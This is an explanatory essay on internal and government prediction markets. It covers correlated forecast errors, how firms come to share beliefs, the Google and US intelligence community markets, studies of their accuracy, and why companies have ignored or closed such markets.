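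Before the project ships, a manager can see only the diversity of the forecasts and may easily mistake low diversity for knowledge. In the earlier example, 500 forecasts would typically have a standard deviation of about 4.5 weeks. Anyone who treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.2 weeks for the average, but its typical error is 4.6 weeks. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a similar warning about panels of judges. If twelve judges' biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their judgments reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. It also cuts random noise to 29% of one judge's, so the panel is much more consistent than a single judge but almost as biased.

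### How a company comes to share its mistakes

People often choose employers whose plans they believe in, and employers favor applicants who share that belief. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) uses a theoretical model to show that shared beliefs can arise, often unintentionally, from a firm's screening of applicants, from employees' choice of where to work, and from learning together under a manager. The model predicts stronger agreement among more important employees and in older, more successful firms, and the shared beliefs can outlast the people who first held them. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2001) shows how a manager with a very strong belief about the right course attracts staff who agree.

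This can happen even in well-managed firms. In a working paper with the same title as the 2010 article, Van den Steen reasons that when results depend on good decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions, because they expect those colleagues to do the right thing. Agreement also means a firm doesn't have to police decisions. But an outsider with different beliefs would think the average firm in the model spends too much on making its staff alike.

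A team that chooses its own new members can preserve a majority that arose by chance. Suppose seven of a team's twelve members are optimists. If people leave at random, on average seven-twelfths of those who leave are optimists. If interviewers prefer people like themselves strongly enough that optimists get more than seven-twelfths of the new jobs, the majority tends to grow. In Arbuzov's simulations, a weaker preference is enough when the pool of applicants is larger, and giving the two groups equal seats on the hiring panel removes the majority's advantage. These models show how uniformity could arise, but they don't measure how uniform real companies are.

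A company's forecasts can become more optimistic without any good news when doubters leave. Suppose eight members of a team give a project a 70% chance of success and two give it 20%, for an average of 60%. If the two doubters resign, the average rises to 70% and the disagreement disappears. A director watching the forecast would see growing confidence and a new consensus, although the project has not improved.

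Staff who remain also read the same project tracker and attend the same briefings, so one mistaken date can enter hundreds of forecasts. AI models are a newer source of shared errors. Spiro put 568 forecasting questions to three models from 2024, each made by a different company, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro did not detect any influence of AI models on human forecasts at Metaculus, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users forecast better than any of the three models. Newer models may not solve the problem, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that more capable models' errors were more strongly correlated.

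### A colleague ten feet away

Google's market provides unusually precise evidence of how opinions spread inside a company, because Cowgill and colleagues had the coordinates of employees' desks and a record of every office move. For each trade, they calculated which positions the buyer's and seller's coworkers already held, then tested whether traders tended to take the same side as the people nearby.

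When a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, this raised a trader's chance of betting on it too by 12 to 20 percentage points, so an even chance became roughly 62 to 70%. In the fitted model, the effect halves when the distance doubles, so little of it remains at 100 feet. A five-foot wall between neighbouring desks made no difference, but employees on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than employees in different cities.

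Physical distance predicted who traded alike better than working relationships did, and friendships didn't predict it reliably. Cowgill and colleagues suggest this is because many of the questions were marginal to people's jobs. An engineer might not arrange a meeting to discuss whether another team will launch on time, but she'll talk about it with whoever sits beside her.

Neighbours might also trade alike because managers seat similar people together, rather than because neighbours influence each other. The researchers tested this using the fact that employees in the United States moved desks about every 90 days. If similarity were the explanation, people should already trade like the colleagues they will sit beside three months later, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. Traders did resemble their current officemates and the people who had sat near them three months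 before, which fits with people continuing to talk after they move apart.

The test makes influence the likelier explanation, but Google didn't assign desks at random. Colleagues who move together to start a new project will hear the same news about it even if they never discuss the market. However, the pattern remained after controlling for shared projects and managers.

Neighbours may trade alike because one has told the other something true, so similar trades don't necessarily mean shared errors. The Google study didn't test whether desk talk made prices less accurate. Experiments elsewhere give more reason for concern. *Shared Item-Level Error* summarises 2011 work by Lorenz and colleagues, which found that social influence makes estimates converge without making them more accurate. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose members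 started with a stronger common bias made larger prediction errors and earned less in all three versions of the experiment. Their members also gave more weight to each other's opinions, perhaps because they mistook agreement for confirmation.

### Counting common knowledge once

Pooling forecasts can overstate the evidence that forecasters share. Suppose a project seems equally likely to be late or on time until a memo to all staff gives them reason to think a delay is twice as likely as an on-time finish. Ten colleagues who know nothing else each report a 67% chance of delay. If the organiser treats these forecasts as ten separate pieces of evidence and multiplies their odds, the result is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 1, because all ten forecasts are based on the same memo.

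Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001), in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, proposed multiplying people's forecasts together, with adjustments for each person's attitude to risk. This worked well when everybody's information was private. Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, then tried to avoid double counting public information by asking each person for two forecasts, a best bet and one based only on what everybody knew. The organiser divides the first by the second, which leaves the private information, and multiplies the results together. If everyone has seen the same public information, the organiser can then count it once.

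Suppose three of the ten colleagues each have independent private evidence that doubles the odds of delay again, so they report 4 to 1. Dividing out the memo leaves odds of 2 to 1 from each of those three and 1 to 1 from the other seven. Multiplying these and counting the memo once gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance of delay.

Chen and colleagues paid people for their best bet using a logarithmic scoring rule. For the second forecast, they matched each person with whoever had given the most similar answer and paid more for a closer match. Since nobody could see anyone else's private information, people would naturally agree on the public information. To discourage them from agreeing on an uninformative answer, Chen and colleagues also paid more when the partner's answer gave a higher probability to the true outcome.

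They tested the method on Stanford students in five sessions of nine to eleven people. The students saw balls drawn from an urn, some privately and some shared, and had to work out which of ten outcomes was true. The table shows how far each method's probabilities were from those of someone who had seen every draw. 0% is a perfect match, and 100% is no better than having no information.

| Who saw the public draws | Market | Best individual | Pooling, uncorrected | Pooling, corrected |
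|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone, two draws | 64% | 70% | 157% | 62% |
| Everyone, two draws | 69% | 65% | 205% | 56% |
| Everyone, one draw | 81% | 62% | 152% | 43% |
| Half the group, one draw | 53% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone, one of two different draws | 52% | 77% | 58% | 66% |

Uncorrected pooling did worse than a forecast made with no information in three of the five sessions. The corrected version beat the best individual every time and the market four times out of five, though twice by only a few points. It lost to both the market and uncorrected pooling in the last session, where different people had seen different public draws. That session most resembles a company, where engineers share one set of facts and salespeople another.

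The method also assumes that people can tell which of their information is shared. An engineer can tell that a memo to all staff is shared, but she may not realise that she and her colleagues picked up their estimate of three weeks for testing from one another. If she reports that estimate as her own judgement, the method does not correct for it.

### Forecasts before the meeting, and forecasters from outside

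A simpler precaution is to collect everyone's forecast before they discuss the question. In a model by Lu Hong and colleagues, rewarding people for being right when others were wrong improved collective accuracy, while letting them copy each other's ways of forecasting reduced it. A company could collect private forecasts before and after each project meeting and, once enough projects had finished, check which set was more accurate.

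Forecasts collected after discussion may well be better than the first set, since the poll that beat a double auction in Healy and colleagues' experiment let people revise their estimates after seeing the group's. Discussion helps most when each person knows a different part of the answer. Collecting the first forecasts separately records what people thought before the most senior person spoke, but it can't remove the influence of months of conversation between colleagues who sit near each other.

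Outside forecasters can help with errors that the whole staff share. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* considers a panel of different types of people, where members of the same type tend to make the same mistakes. The most accurate type should be the majority in a small panel, but in a large one the majority should be the type whose members' errors are least alike, because averaging removes more of their error.

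Suppose outsiders know less about the project than the staff in the earlier example. Their individual errors have a standard deviation of eight weeks, but the errors have no shared bias and a correlation of only 0.1. One outsider's forecast has an expected squared error of 64, compared with 41 for one employee's. Averaging 50 forecasts from each group reduces the expected squared error to 7.6 for outsiders and 21.4 for employees. If the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, weighting the two averages equally reduces it slightly further, to 7.2.

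These figures favour outsiders because they are based on the assumption that outsiders have no bias of their own. A company would have to check that against actual results. An AI company, for example, couldn't assume that critics of the industry are unbiased. Outsiders also need information to be useful, and if it all comes from the company's slides, they'll inherit the company's mistakes. Staff from other departments are easier to trust with confidential material, though they came through the same hiring process.

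### Can a few contrarians correct the price?

Defenders of markets can reply that a market price can be accurate even when the average employee is wrong. In *When Differences Make A Difference*, Hanson wrote that his view of prediction markets has almost no relation to Page's ideas about diversity. A poll that averages forecasts counts everyone equally, but a market lets a well-informed person bet heavily against the crowd and profit from its mistake. Google's most successful traders bet against the optimists.

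How far a contrarian can move the price depends on how much she has to bet. Suppose 20 colleagues think a project has a 75% chance of shipping on time and one engineer thinks 30%. If they all have equal balances and the kind of risk aversion that makes the price an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, the price will be about 73%. The engineer would need 25 times as much money as each of her colleagues to bring it down to 50%.

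She could earn that much if the market ran for long enough and let her keep her winnings. Suppose she is right about the odds, the traders bet on ten such projects one after another, and seven are late. If nobody changes their beliefs, the ratio of her wealth to a colleague's is multiplied by 0.70/0.25, or 2.8, each time a project is late, and by 0.30/0.75, or 0.4, each time one is on time. After ten projects she has about 86 times as much as each colleague, and the price of the next contract is about 38%. If the company resets everyone's balance each quarter, as Google did, she has to start again.

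Traders at Google quickly corrected errors that anyone could exploit without risk. When the bids on a question added up to more than the full payout, traders could make a certain profit, but according to Cowgill and colleagues, these opportunities typically lasted only about two minutes. Optimism about deadlines lasted for months. To bet against it, traders needed an opinion about somebody else's project and had to wait until the end of the quarter for a small chance of a better prize.

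Cowgill and Zitzewitz list thin trading, weak incentives and limited entry among the problems of corporate markets, and each makes it harder for a contrarian to correct the price. Limited entry is the most serious when the whole staff share a mistake, because the one person who knows better may be a rejected applicant or former employee, who can't trade. A contrarian also needs questions that resolve soon. If a question takes ten years, her balance can't grow in time to affect the price.

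## Did the US intelligence agencies' market give dissenting analysts a voice?

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market gave American analysts a way to record their disagreement with official judgements, but very little of that disagreement seems to have reached policymakers. The market ran for about ten years on a classified network. One insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market.

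An intelligence report can hide doubts, as the green slide does. When analysts report on whether a civil war will spread, their reviewers and managers, and often other agencies, have to agree on the wording. An analyst who thinks the war is much more likely to spread than her colleagues do may lose the argument in a meeting, and the official who reads the report may never learn of the disagreement. She isn't forecasting her employer's success, so the optimism that inflated Google's deadline prices is less of a danger. But she works in a hierarchy that has already taken a position, as does the engineer who doubts the September launch.

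### A market without an owner

In July 2003, the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East, a day after its announcement caused an outcry about betting on terrorism. The intelligence agencies' own market drew less attention and lasted much longer. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) traces its history. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, launched it in 2010 with the office that oversees standards of analysis for the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

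About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, an average of 44 each, but participation was very uneven. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, report that several hundred of the thousands of participants took part frequently.

IARPA develops new methods, so it needed another office to take over the market and get its prices into intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took over the market but later returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

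Neither Samotin and colleagues nor Stastny and Lehner explain whether people traded under their own names or who could see their records, so it is hard to establish how anonymous the traders were. Complete anonymity is unlikely, because agencies log what staff do on classified networks. Even if colleagues saw only a pseudonym, somebody could presumably have matched a trade to an employee.

One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed speculated that mid-level staff would be apprehensive about numerical forecasts because "it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate." This fear of having their errors on record is different from a fear of contradicting the boss.

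### Ninety-nine forecasts from 41 reports

Comparing the market with the agencies' reports is difficult because analysts usually express likelihood in words. Stastny and Lehner therefore asked other analysts to turn the words into numbers.

Stastny and Lehner began with 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014, covering more than 30 regions. Each report gave the consensus of several analysts from different agencies, who were among the leading experts on its subject. Stastny and Lehner wrote questions based on the forecasts in these reports. In their invented example, the analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence, and add that one group might confront another's militia. The resulting question asks whether, before 1 January 2014, fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week.

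This produced 99 usable questions. Seventy-one had precise criteria for resolution, and 28 kept the vague language of the reports, leaving the market's administrators to rule on what had happened. The administrators posted all 99 on the market. Separately, five experienced analysts who had not worked on the reports answered the same questions in four steps:

1. Before reading the report, each reader gave a personal probability for the event.
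2. After reading it, the reader gave the probability that the report seemed to imply. Stastny and Lehner call this the imputed probability.
3. The reader adjusted the imputed probability for events since the report came out.
4. The reader gave a revised personal probability.

One to four readers answered each question. Stastny and Lehner compared each answer with the market's price on the same day and measured how far both probabilities were from the outcome.

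| Source of the probability | Average distance from the outcome (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Report, as readers understood it | 41.6 |
| Report, adjusted by readers for later events | 39.4 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 37.1 |
| Market price | 30.2 |

The market was 11.4 points closer to the truth than the reports, a gap far too large for chance to explain. It was more accurate on 69 of the 99 questions.

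Newer information seems to explain little of the market's lead, although the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out and traders could use any news from that period. If newer information explained the lead, it should have been largest after the longest delays, but it shrank from 17 points for delays of up to 35 days to less than 2 points for delays of more than 50. Letting readers adjust for later events also closed only about a fifth of the gap. However, the delays were not random, and the questions with long delays may have differed in other ways.

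The market still made large errors. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, while both the reports and the market implied that many more would. The market gave 15 events a chance of between 60% and 80%, and 4 of them happened. A constant forecast of 18% would have missed by about 30 percentage points on average, the same as the market. A rough calculation from the published ranges gives a Brier score of about 0.14 for the market and 0.15 for the constant forecast (lower is better).

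The comparison is a little unfair to the market, since nobody knew in advance that so few of the events would happen. The market's prices also separated likely events from unlikely ones at the extremes. All six events that traders priced above 80% happened, and only one of the 33 they priced below 20% did. But as at HP, the staff's forecasts missed in much the same direction as the official ones. This may be because the questions came from passages that warned of trouble, and neither their writers nor the traders discounted the warnings enough.

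### Did the numbers represent the reports?

The comparison depends on whether five readers correctly understood what the reports implied. Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the readers probably let their own opinions influence the numbers. They had stated a personal probability for each event just before reading the report, and people find it hard to set aside a figure they have just given.

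Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' personal probabilities and the ones they imputed to the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also tended to impute more accurate forecasts to the reports. That correlation was 0.98, though it came from only five readers, a very small sample. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the apparent quality of a report depended a good deal on who read it.

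Mandel also pointed out that the readers' own forecasts, made without a crowd's help, were not significantly less accurate than the market's in squared error. After reading the reports, the readers were marginally more accurate than the market. Unlike the reports' authors, who had to write on the topics they were given, the market's traders could choose which questions to answer, change their forecasts whenever they liked and learn from clear feedback.

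In a reply, Stastny and Lehner argued that some correlation is inevitable because both numbers concern the same event. If someone forecasts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies out a website's forecasts, the two sets of figures will rise and fall together even though the copying is perfect. To allow for this, they compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal ones, which could not have influenced them. The average correlation was 0.26 between different readers and 0.43 within the same reader. From this, they estimated that readers' own opinions explained about 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities.

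Their answer deals well with the correlation, but it doesn't show that the imputed numbers were what the reports' authors believed. The researchers accept this. They say they were measuring the reports as readers understood them, and that an author who wrote "fair chance" may have had no number in mind.

That narrower finding still holds, and it matters for anyone who has to act on a report. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their imputed probabilities differed by 50 points or more. If experienced analysts can read the same report and come away with 20% and 70%, a busy official is unlikely to do better, whereas a market price at least gives everyone the same number. Such loose wording can also hide disagreement among the analysts who wrote the report.

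Nobody asked the people who wrote the reports for probabilities, so the study doesn't establish that the market's forecasts were more accurate than theirs would have been. Mandel's analysis doesn't establish that a lone analyst is as good as the market, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. On Stastny and Lehner's measure, the readers' own forecasts were about seven points further from the truth than the market's. Mandel proposed a cleaner test, in which analysts working in the usual way and market traders would answer the same questions.

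Readers who changed their minds after reading a report usually moved towards its conclusion, and this made them less accurate slightly more often than more accurate (81 times against 72). In 37 cases a reader moved away from the conclusion, and 32 of those changes were improvements. Stastny and Lehner suggest that these readers had learned something from a report's analysis that its conclusion did not reflect. Recent news may partly explain the result, since 95% of all changes were towards what readers thought the report implied after allowing for later events. The result is small, but it is a reason to keep the view of an analyst who has read the evidence and disagrees with the conclusion.

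### A poll of outsiders did better

While the market was running, IARPA paid several teams to compete at forecasting world events by other means. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It ran prediction polls with members of the public. Samotin and colleagues attribute its success to putting people in teams, to training them in habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before, and to giving more weight to the forecasters with the best records, whom the project called superforecasters.

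IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Unlike the market's traders, the project's forecasters had no access to secret information. The project's best method was still 34.7% more accurate, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

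The 139-question test compared a poll of the public, including superforecasters and ordinary participants, with a market of intelligence staff. The two groups differed in who took part, how they gave their forecasts and how the organisers combined them, so the test can't show which difference mattered. Versions of a stronger claim have circulated since November 2013, when a newspaper column reported that the project's top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst with access to secret intercepts. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed by then, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

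The following year the project opened a market for superforecasters only, and it was not significantly more or less accurate than the poll on the same questions. This suggests that a market can do as well as a good poll if skilled people trade in it. The agencies might therefore have gained more from finding their best forecasters and giving them extra weight than from replacing the market.

For a dissenter, though, a poll has the advantage that Manski pointed out. It shows how much people disagree, which a single price can't do. The Atlas Institute (2026) notes that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has seen value in collecting forecasts from across the agencies to find where analysts disagree.

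### Who read the forecasts?

Few people outside the market seem to have used its prices. One of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed in 2021 and 2022 put the number of reports that cited the market at 10 to 20. If that is right, the agencies collected roughly 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts for every such report. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put the project's forecasts into a finished report.

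The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. Samotin and colleagues grouped the interviewees' explanations into five categories, and many interviewees gave more than one explanation.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bureaucratic politics: analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 15 | 60% |
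| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 14 | 56% |
| Analysts and officials did not know, or did not believe, that the forecasts were accurate | 12 | 48% |
| The system was hard to use or took too much time | 2 | 8% |
| People distrusted a method they could not follow | 2 | 8% |

The gap between the first three obstacles and the last two is clear, but the order of the first three depends on one or two interviewees. The numbers also come mainly from answers to a question about how to make future forecasting programmes last, so they reflect opinions about what would help as much as about what went wrong. Most interviewees had some earlier connection with forecasting projects or the researchers, so they were probably more sympathetic to the market than their colleagues were.

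The interviews suggest that few people felt any need to respond to the market's forecasts. One interviewee called the forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant" and expected that policymakers would mean to read them but rarely do so. An official argued that most big foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. An analyst who had ignored the market said he had assumed its traders were "bored in the IC" (the intelligence community) and had no real job.

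One interviewee called the market disruptive because it gave everyone's view equal value regardless of seniority. This would make it useful to a junior analyst with an unpopular opinion, but it also gives senior analysts, whose careers rest on their expertise, a reason to leave the market's price out of reports.

The market was easier to ignore because its forecasts came without reasons. Traders could exchange explanations on the platform, but one interviewee said that neither the market nor the Good Judgment Project had systematically compiled them for readers. A policymaker who sees a market probability of 35% for an event that a report calls "likely" can't tell whether the traders have noticed something the report's writers missed or are less well informed.

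Samotin and colleagues conclude that policymakers' lack of interest was the most basic problem, because a senior official who asked to see the forecasts would have given analysts a reason to cite them. That seems right, and it fits the market's history, in which an office took it on and later gave it back. But depending on a powerful sponsor is awkward for a system meant to carry unwelcome views, since the sponsor may lose interest when the forecasts cast doubt on a policy they favour.

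Sixty percent of the interviewees supported a firmer rule that would require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. One thought this would stop analysis from being "politicized and cherry-picked" on its way up the chain of command. Others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality, or resent it enough to undermine the system.

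### Dissent in a footnote

An agency that rejects a conclusion in a joint estimate can already make readers notice the disagreement by having its objection printed in the document. The best-known case is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which concluded that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate and gave its reasons in the same document. The objection did not prevent the war, but anyone who read the full estimate could see who disagreed and why.

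Unlike the market's prices, a printed dissent has an identified author, includes an argument and appears where the reader will see it. But it belongs to an agency, so a junior analyst who disagrees with her own agency can't add a footnote by herself. By the time her managers have settled their position, her doubts may have disappeared from the record.

Other channels only partly help a dissenting analyst. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' standards for analysis, requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly, but those who write the report choose the alternatives. The directive also provides for an ombudsman who hears complaints about bias and political pressure. Like a company hotline, the ombudsman is there for misconduct, and so is of little use to an analyst who disagrees in good faith, such as one who thinks her colleagues'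 60% estimate should be 30%.

The market could have filled that gap, because a dissenting analyst could trade without anyone's permission. Combining the market with written reports would make sense. If the price differed widely from a report's conclusion, the report's authors could print the price with traders' best arguments against that conclusion and explain why they disagreed. Samotin and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts would fit the directive's existing requirement for alternative analysis, so the agencies might not need a new rule.

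### Cosmic Bazaar and other successors

Research on forecasting continued as the American market was closing. In May 2020 IARPA completed a nearly three-year programme that combined human judgement with machine forecasts, and it reports a 10% gain in accuracy over the best human-only systems. But the market had not closed because it was inaccurate, and greater accuracy would not have given any office a duty to use its forecasts.

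In 2022 the National Intelligence Council, which had once given the market back, was preparing to pilot another crowd forecasting platform. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that besides building a platform, the agencies had to decide how to present its forecasts to their leaders and to policymakers. As of 2026, there is little public sign that the pilot has changed what policymakers read.

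Britain opened its own system, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff using it to estimate, for example, the chance that China would invade Taiwan by a given date. With forecasters from so many parts of government, it should be harder to guess who disagreed with an official view, as it was when Google opened its market to all staff. The wider group may also include people who don't share one agency's assumptions.

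Other governments have followed. In *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries, and alliances*, Adam Siegel, whose company Cultivate Labs wrote software for the American market, spoke with the journalist Sasha Ingber about Swedish forecasting in support of Ukraine and Japanese forecasting on the politics of the Moon. Siegel has also sold such systems to businesses. His earlier venture, Inkling Markets, had Ford, Chevron and the Defense Department as clients, according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015).

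These programmes show that governments still want crowd forecasts, but the American market's 190,000 forecasts show that wide participation is a poor measure of influence. A better measure would be how often a forecast that contradicted an official judgement led somebody to revise that judgement or defend it in writing. Samotin and colleagues recommend studying Cosmic Bazaar to learn how a programme's design affects its use, and counting such cases would be a good way to start.

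## Why have companies ignored or closed their internal forecasting systems?

Some managers have closed internal prediction markets because they disliked the forecasts, but among the markets whose history is known, more seem to have faded because nobody in authority used them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz briefly mention in their 2013 draft that they knew of four companies where senior management had shut down or limited a market after traders forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became "a high-profile debacle" that they thought most readers would have heard of, though they could not name it.

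Little else about the four cases is public. Cowgill and Zitzewitz do not give the prices, report how the other three projects turned out, or explain what "limited" meant, which could range from cancelling one question to excluding most of the staff. They only guess at the managers' motives. Some of the forecasts may have been wrong, and some managers may have had other reasons for stepping in. Four is also a small number compared with the hundred or more companies that had run internal markets by 2009, according to the economist Koleman Strumpf, who edited The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009). But a company that closes a market to suppress bad news has reason to keep quiet about it, so there were probably other cases.

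### Bad news at Microsoft and Google

*Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) gives a first-hand account of one closure. It lists markets in nine of the company's product and finance groups, at least 12 of them on project schedules. Berg, an organiser of the markets, called the schedule markets "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so." He reported that the date range with the highest price was usually the right one, and when it wasn't, the right one was usually next to it. This is his impression, because he had too little data to score the forecasts properly and often had no official forecast to compare them with.

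Berg also reported that some schedule markets "undermined management" and that Microsoft ended one before its planned closing date. He didn't name the product or give the prices. This may be one of the four closures that Cowgill and Zitzewitz reported, so it can't be counted as a separate case.

Part of the trouble was that everyone taking part could see the prices, so a team could learn that its project was late before its managers had a plan for the delay. Berg added that good project managers are reluctant to accept that a schedule is outside their control. Some also worried that forecasting a delay would cause it.

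Traders in Google's internal prediction market bet heavily against a senior hire that the company had failed to make for six quarters. Management then adjusted its plans for the new team and, according to an executive, made hard decisions about the type of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz present this as an example of embarrassment increasing effort, but six missed targets would have given management a reason to act even without a market. The researchers had hoped to test whether markets affected results by randomly choosing which of Google's targets would have one. They dropped the plan after calculating that there were too few suitable targets to detect anything but an implausibly large effect.

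Unlike the managers at Microsoft, the Google executive could present the bad news and the remedy together. Google's organisers had also set up the market partly to show staff which targets management cared about, so executives had little reason to object when staff expressed opinions about those targets.

### What managers could lose

Cowgill and Zitzewitz's first explanation for the four cases is that managers may prefer vague measures of their performance. Suppose a director's project fails in December. Without a market, she can blame a late supplier, and the board may be unable to tell whether she was careless or unlucky. If staff trading in a market had put the chance of success at 20% in June, the board could ask why she kept spending. Executives who expect disappointing results have the most to lose from such an early measure.

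The theory that managers reject prediction markets because they fear what the forecasts might reveal is plausible but has only indirect support. Adam Siegel, whose company Inkling sold prediction market software, listed "scared senior management" among three reasons that trials fail. In his experience, people with the authority to introduce a market were often too nervous about information that might make them look bad. As a vendor, Siegel had an interest in blaming customers, but his other two reasons were more ordinary. Companies asked unsuitable questions or recruited too few traders.

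Strumpf expected the opposition to come mainly from middle managers, who control what reaches the top and would lobby against anything that threatened this role. In the four cases, though, the request came from senior management. A chief executive has to impress a board and investors, much as a project manager has to impress a director, so bad news may be unwelcome at the top too.

Another possibility is that senior managers already knew about the problems, so the market mainly revealed them to everyone else. Nobody has shown this in any of the four cases. An example from Siegel in The Journal of Prediction Markets suggests the opposite. An energy company was installing Windows Vista for 10,000 people, and the project was late and over budget. Three vice-presidents shared responsibility for it, but their direct lieutenants were hiding the size of the problem from them. The project manager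 thought that going over the lieutenants' heads would be political suicide.

If executives object only to the news spreading, they could replace the market with a prediction poll and keep the results to themselves.

Executives might also want to protect their staff's optimism. Economists have built models in which optimistic employees work harder or accept lower pay, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite some evidence that employers benefit. One study found that overconfident truck drivers chose more training. Another found that overconfident employees chose contracts that paid well only for exceptional results, which lowered the employer's costs. But mergers made by overconfident chief executives were followed by poorer returns for shareholders.

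None of these studies tested whether a late project finishes sooner if its staff think it is on time. Even if it does, the company's executives still need to know that the project is late, so that they don't book advertising for a product that won't be ready.

### Inside information and lawsuits

An accurate prediction market can also create a legal problem for a publicly traded company. If the forecast shows that an important product is about to fail, every employee who sees it may know something that investors don't. The company then has to restrict those employees' share trading or disclose the problem early.

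Google most wanted forecasts about matters such as acquisitions, which only a small group knew about, but asking more people for a probability would have made them all insiders. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, described this as the main difficulty with the company's first prediction market in *Hal Varian on Taking the Academic Approach to Business (Ep. 69)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2019). Google therefore kept the targets that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions, off the market.

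Varian's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that company prediction markets are also rare in the many countries that have allowed insider trading or failed to enforce laws against it. This is a good objection to the law as a general explanation, but the law does help explain why companies avoid their most valuable questions, and markets limited to less valuable questions are easier to abandon. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, also argued that the rules may discourage companies from experimenting with such markets. Firm X, whose market ran for almost five years, faced less legal risk because it is privately owned, although its questions were about outside events anyway.

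A record of prices could also hurt a company in court, because if a product failed and investors sued, it would show what staff had expected and when. Strumpf wrote that some firms had avoided prediction markets for fear of lawsuits or regulation, but he didn't name the firms or say which kind of lawsuit they feared. No company is known to have closed a market because of a lawsuit.

### Hanson's political explanation

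Robin Hanson thinks companies reject prediction markets because the markets interfere with office politics. In an interview with Hanania, in *Futarchy*, he said that people in business, as elsewhere, have agendas and are not always honest. A market would reward them for telling the truth. That makes markets attractive in theory, but Hanson thinks it is also why people in power don't want them.

His example, which Yagudin and colleagues quote, is a hiring committee whose leader claims to want the best person for the company but actually wants somebody decent who will support his own faction. A market forecasting which candidate would perform best would expose the difference. The leader would resist it because he wants to be able to "pretend to do A while really doing B." The same reasoning applies to a late project. If nobody has estimated the probability of success, a manager can say the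 failure surprised him, and his superiors can accept the excuse.

Hanson's explanation goes further than the yes-men model, in which employees distort their reports because of how the firm pays them. In his account, managers may not want an accurate answer at all, so better forecasts or software would not win their support.

The experience of one of Siegel's clients, a global consumer products company, fits this view. The organisers of its market said that overcoming management's resistance and inertia took a good year, and that setting up the market was very easy by comparison. Berg reported hearing people at Microsoft object that markets are "anti-management" and that needing one is a sign of a dysfunctional organisation. But he also heard people ask who would pay and why, and claim that existing forecasts were adequate.

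### The practical explanation

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that prediction markets fail to catch on than about why. They say political disruption may play a part but write more about practical obstacles. A market has to be cheap enough to run, answer questions worth more than it costs, attract enough good traders and avoid damaging morale. A company might abandon a market that fails to meet any one of these conditions.

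Most of the cost of an internal market is people's time. Siegel advised clients to expect one or two people to spend 8 to 12 hours a week on a market for the first three months, and 2 to 4 hours a week after that. The traders' time can cost more. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of 20 employees, paid between $50 and $500 an hour, who each spend one to four hours on a question, so a single forecast costs between $1,000 and $40,000. They estimate the wage cost of Google's market at about $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. The $1.5 million estimate is about 15 times what Google would have spent on prizes over ten quarters.

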